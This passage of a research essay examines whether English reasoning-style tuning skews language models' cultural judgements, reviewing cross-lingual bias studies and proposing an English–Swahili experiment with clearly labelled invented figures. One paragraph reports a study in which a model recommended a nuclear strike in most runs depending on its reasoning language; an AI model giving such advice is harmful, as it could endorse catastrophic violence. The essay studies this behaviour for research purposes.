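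Slow thinking can also be holistic in the cultural psychologists' sense. Someone could deliberate for a week about who has helped whom in the family, which would be both System 2 thinking and holistic. Ziabari and colleagues call System 2 "analytical", but they mean step-by-step thinking, not the opposite of holistic. Tuning a model towards System 2 therefore tunes it towards a Western style only if all the examples of careful thought are of a Western kind.

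GPT-4o wrote nearly all of those examples. Tao and colleagues had placed its default answers close to Finland's on the map of the world's values, but a general bias would affect both answers in a pair. The greater risk is that GPT-4o's answers show only a narrow range of careful thought. If its deliberate answers recommend independent choice more often than its intuitive ones, a model trained on them will learn to favor independent choice as it learns to deliberate.

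The reviewers were unlikely to catch this. They were a faculty member and two PhD students, all specialists in cognitive science, and they checked whether the answers fitted the formal definitions of the two systems. They also used a program to confirm that the questions covered a wide range of topics, but 150 topics can all come from one society. Some plainer faults may have slipped through as well. The published list of the experts' examples gives the same question, about a seafood restaurant, for three different shortcuts. One is the planning fallacy, which has nothing to do with restaurants. (This could be a printing mistake.)

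The tests can bias the choice between models, though not the models themselves. One CSQA question asks what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time. The options are "lower expectations", "encourage", "fear", "time test" and "tell story", which is the right answer. The System 2 model chose "encourage", explaining that the teacher might encourage quiet behaviour. Ziabari and colleagues comment that this misses a "culturally familiar" act, and cultural familiarity is a fair description of what the question tests. Teachers in another country might sing, or might not have a nap time.

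Still, most people anywhere would probably pick the story from those five options. Two other questions the System 2 model got wrong depend more on where a person lives. One requires knowing what a strip mall is. The other is about what happens to people who spend all their money, and the answer key marks "go broke" as right and "losing money" as wrong. Ziabari and colleagues accept the model's reasoning here but call its answer less idiomatic. A developer who chose System 1 tuning for its higher common-sense scores would partly be selecting for familiarity with American shops and English idiom.

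It is unclear whether System 1 or System 2 tuning would make a model's answers more Western. If the examples present following custom as a mistake, System 2 tuning would push the model towards favouring individual choice. But System 1 tuning rewards the model's first association, which may often be American if the model was trained mostly on English.

Any effect could also be too small to matter. The published examples mostly concern shopping, careers and other personal choices, and Starling's views of countries suggest that a bias may not spread to subjects the tuning doesn't cover. But when Weeber and colleagues tuned political opinions in English, the effect carried over to other languages, so a cultural bias in style data in English, if there is one, plausibly would too.

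### Stereotypes and reasoning in four languages

The closest direct evidence is *Mind the Gap* (Hira, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper at a computational linguistics conference. Hira, Goyal and colleagues tuned a model's reasoning about stereotypes in English, then tested it in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish.

The questions came from MBBQ, a set of short stories about people who differ in, for example, wealth or disability. A story might mention a rich man and a poor man, followed by a question about which of them stole a phone. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version includes the missing information.

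For the tuning, Hira and colleagues turned the stories with clear answers into statements for the model to classify as biased or unbiased. They labelled the right answer to each question "unbiased" and the wrong one "biased". These labels are odd because if the story makes clear that the poor man took the phone, the statement that the rich man took it counts as biased. The task therefore mainly measures whether a model can check a statement against a story.

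Hira and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model write reasoning traces for the statements, then fine-tuned it on the traces that met their standards, including a correct verdict. For preference tuning, they sampled 20 traces per statement, kept the valid ones that reached the right verdict, and marked the best as preferred. Both traces in a preference pair had the same verdict, so the model could learn only from differences in reasoning or wording, much as in reasoning-style tuning. They used DPO and also ORPO, which combines preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning.

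The table shows the percentage of statements classified correctly. The last column is for a model fine-tuned on equal amounts of English and Turkish.

| Test language | Untuned | Fine-tuned in English | Then DPO in English | Then ORPO in English | Fine-tuned in English and Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.0 | 71.3 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| Turkish | 36.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 38.1 |
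| Dutch | 45.7 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| Spanish | 50.8 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Fine-tuning in English raised the score by 11.3 points in English, 6.6 in Turkish and less than one in Dutch and Spanish. Preference tuning then lowered the English score with both methods and raised the Spanish score, with mixed results in the other languages. When Hira and colleagues applied DPO to both languages, English fell from 77.6% to 64.3% and Turkish rose from 38.1% to 47.9%, so the gap between them narrowed partly because the model got worse in English.

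They blame the preference data, in which the preferred and rejected traces often differed only in phrasing. Bhatia and colleagues explained in much the same way why ordinary preference data had little effect on opinions.

We can't conclude much more than this from the figures, because the test had only about 112 to 128 statements per language. Each score has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points, so most of the changes could be due to chance. Random guessing would also get about half the statements right, which is better than most of the scores in Turkish and Dutch.

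Hira and colleagues' main conclusion about bilingual training is wrong. They report that adding Turkish to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy by 39.5 points in Turkish and 38.5 in Dutch, but 39.5 is the difference between the bilingual model's English and Turkish scores (77.6 − 38.1). Compared with English-only fine-tuning, adding Turkish lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in Turkish and 7.3 in Dutch, and raised it by 1.1 in Spanish.

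This error also undermines Hira and colleagues' conclusion that models do better in other languages by falling back on English reasoning. They measured "language drift", the share of a trace's tokens that are not in the language of the question. After English-only fine-tuning, drift was 60% in Turkish, 77% in Dutch and 81% in Spanish. Adding Turkish examples raised it to 84% in Turkish and 95% in Spanish, and barely changed it in Dutch. But accuracy in Turkish fell as drift rose.

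They also describe stereotyped traces, in which a model connected poverty or mental illness with someone's behaviour although nothing in the story did. They say these failures were more pronounced outside English but don't give counts. They calculated bias scores only for untuned models. On ambiguous stories, where a higher score means more reliance on stereotypes, their DeepSeek model scored 0.710 in English, 0.704 in Turkish, 0.660 in Dutch and 0.622 in Spanish. The study therefore shows that skill at a task tuned in English carries over unevenly to other languages, but not that English tuning makes reasoning in those languages more stereotyped or more Western.

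### What carries over from other kinds of tuning

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) ran a much larger study of English-only tuning in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, though it did not cover reasoning. They tuned several models to avoid stereotypes or insults and tested them in up to 20 languages. DPO on 25,000 English preference pairs made every model less toxic in English and in the other languages. Supervised fine-tuning on English text rewritten to counter stereotypes also reduced bias scores in nearly all cases.

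This often had drawbacks for users of other languages. After tuning, Llama 3.1 more often continued a prompt in the wrong language. In one example, tuning made its continuation of a German prompt non-toxic, but the continuation was no longer in German. For most models, toxicity fell further in languages with more web text. The tests were mostly translations of English ones about American stereotypes, so they couldn't measure the effect on stereotypes found only in, say, Turkey. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend tuning in the language where people will use the model.

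Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, came closer to separating the tuning language from the test language. They further trained a small model on the same passages from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They then tested each version in 13 languages with 237 statements based on the World Values Survey. For each statement, the model had to choose between two words, such as whether doing interesting work is "important" or "unimportant".

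Between 7% and 43% of the answers changed, depending on the text and the languages. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one tuning language, and the direction of change depended mostly on the test language. If Korean text carried Korean values into the model, tuning in Korean should have had more distinctive effects. However, the model had only 300 million parameters, and its answers matched real survey results poorly even before tuning, so many of the changes may be noise. The tuning also used plain text, not preferences.

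In *Isolating the Language Shell*, a study of reasoning rather than values, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) took correct English solutions to about 7,200 school maths problems and used three versions of each: the original, a full translation, and English with some key terms translated. They fine-tuned two 4-billion-parameter base models on each version, with the questions always in Korean, Chinese or German. Because the steps were the same in all three versions, any difference between the tuned models had to come from the solutions' wording.

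Models tuned on English solutions wrote less than 1% of their reasoning in the language of the question, while those tuned on translations wrote mostly in that language. The effect on accuracy varied by language and model. On harder Korean problems, a Qwen model solved 35.2% after tuning on English solutions, 25.6% after translated ones and 40.8% after mixed ones. In German, it did about equally well after tuning on English solutions (32.0%) and translated ones (32.4%). The Gemma model showed no clear differences in any language.

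Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their translated solutions may keep English habits of explanation, because none of the reasoning was originally written in Korean. Translating the System 1 and System 2 pairs into Swahili would have the same limitation, since the examples would still reflect the same idea of careful thought.

### A test that would settle the matter

Nobody seems to have tuned a model on System 1 or System 2 answers in one language and measured the result against people in several countries. The test would need to vary the tuning data and the test language separately. With English and Swahili, for example, a researcher could compare five versions of one model:

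- the untuned model
- one tuned on English style pairs
- one tuned on the same pairs translated into Swahili
- one tuned on pairs that Tanzanians wrote in Swahili, with their own examples of hasty and careful thinking
- one tuned on the English pairs with the labels shuffled at random, so that neither style wins more often

The shuffled version would show the effect of further training on English alone. The researcher would tune each of the four versions several times with different random starting points, and do this for System 1 as well as System 2.

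People in Tanzania and the United States would write the test questions, and translators would put each set into the other language. Some questions, such as sums, would have a fixed answer. Others would concern everyday judgement, such as what a teacher does before nap time or what to do about an uncle's request. Several hundred people in each country would answer the judgement questions, so that the researcher could compare the model's answers with theirs instead of with one supposedly correct answer.

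The researcher would also have to control the reasoning language. As Kwon and colleagues found, a model tuned on English traces will probably reason in English, unlike one tuned on translations, and the reasoning language alone can change a decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise an imaginary nuclear power that was already winning a conflict. With an English prompt, the model recommended a nuclear strike in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%.

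There were only 30 runs of each kind, and nuclear weapons have special significance in Japanese writing. In Touchent's main experiment, which varied only the prompt language, five of the nine models showed no language effect. But the difference for Sonnet is large enough to justify having each tuned model answer every question twice, reasoning once in English and once in Swahili. Reasoning in Swahili will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning worked better on average when it rewarded reasoning in English rather than in the user's language. The advantage was especially large in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. The questions with fixed answers would show how much of any change comes from this loss of ability.

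Finally, the researcher needs to check that the tuning changed the reasoning style. One way is the train-strike comparison described earlier. This check also needs the untuned model as a baseline, because styles may already differ by language. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found broadly similar mixes of reasoning behaviour across languages, but somewhat more reframing of the problem in English and more logical reasoning in Chinese.

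The next table uses invented numbers to show how the comparison would work. Each number is the percentage of everyday questions on which the model gives the most common local answer.

| Model | Tanzanian questions in Swahili | American questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 58 | 70 |
| English pairs | 52 | 71 |
| Same pairs in Swahili | 53 | 71 |
| Pairs written by Tanzanians | 60 | 69 |
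| English pairs, shuffled labels | 58 | 70 |

The untuned model already agrees less with Tanzanians than with Americans, so the effect of style tuning is the change in each score. The English pairs lower agreement by 6 points in Tanzania and raise it by 1 in the United States, a relative shift of 7 points towards Americans. The translated pairs cause a shift of 6 points, so most of the effect comes from what the examples say rather than their language. The shuffled pairs cause no shift, which rules out English training in general as the cause.

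The test would have to be fairly large to detect this 7-point shift. With 1,000 questions per country, the standard error of the shift would be about 3 points if the four scores were independent. With 120 questions, roughly as many as Hira and colleagues had per language, it would be about 9 points. Using the same questions before and after tuning would reduce both errors.

Other results would mean different things:

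| Result after tuning on English pairs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Reasoning style changes in English but not in Swahili | The style doesn't carry over, so any cultural shift in Swahili has another cause |
| Style changes in both languages, but agreement with people doesn't | A model can learn the style without a cultural skew |
| Agreement falls equally in both countries | Tuning has damaged everyday judgement in general |
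| Agreement falls only in Tanzania, and translated pairs have the same effect | The content of the examples carries the skew |
| Agreement falls only in Tanzania, and translated pairs have no such effect | The language of the examples matters |
| Agreement falls only in Tanzania, and shuffled pairs have the same effect | Further training on English is responsible, not the reasoning style |

The computing would be cheap. Ziabari and colleagues used about 800 hours on one type of graphics processor for all their experiments. Most of the cost would come from paying people to write the Swahili pairs and questions, and from surveying enough Tanzanians and Americans to know what each group would answer.
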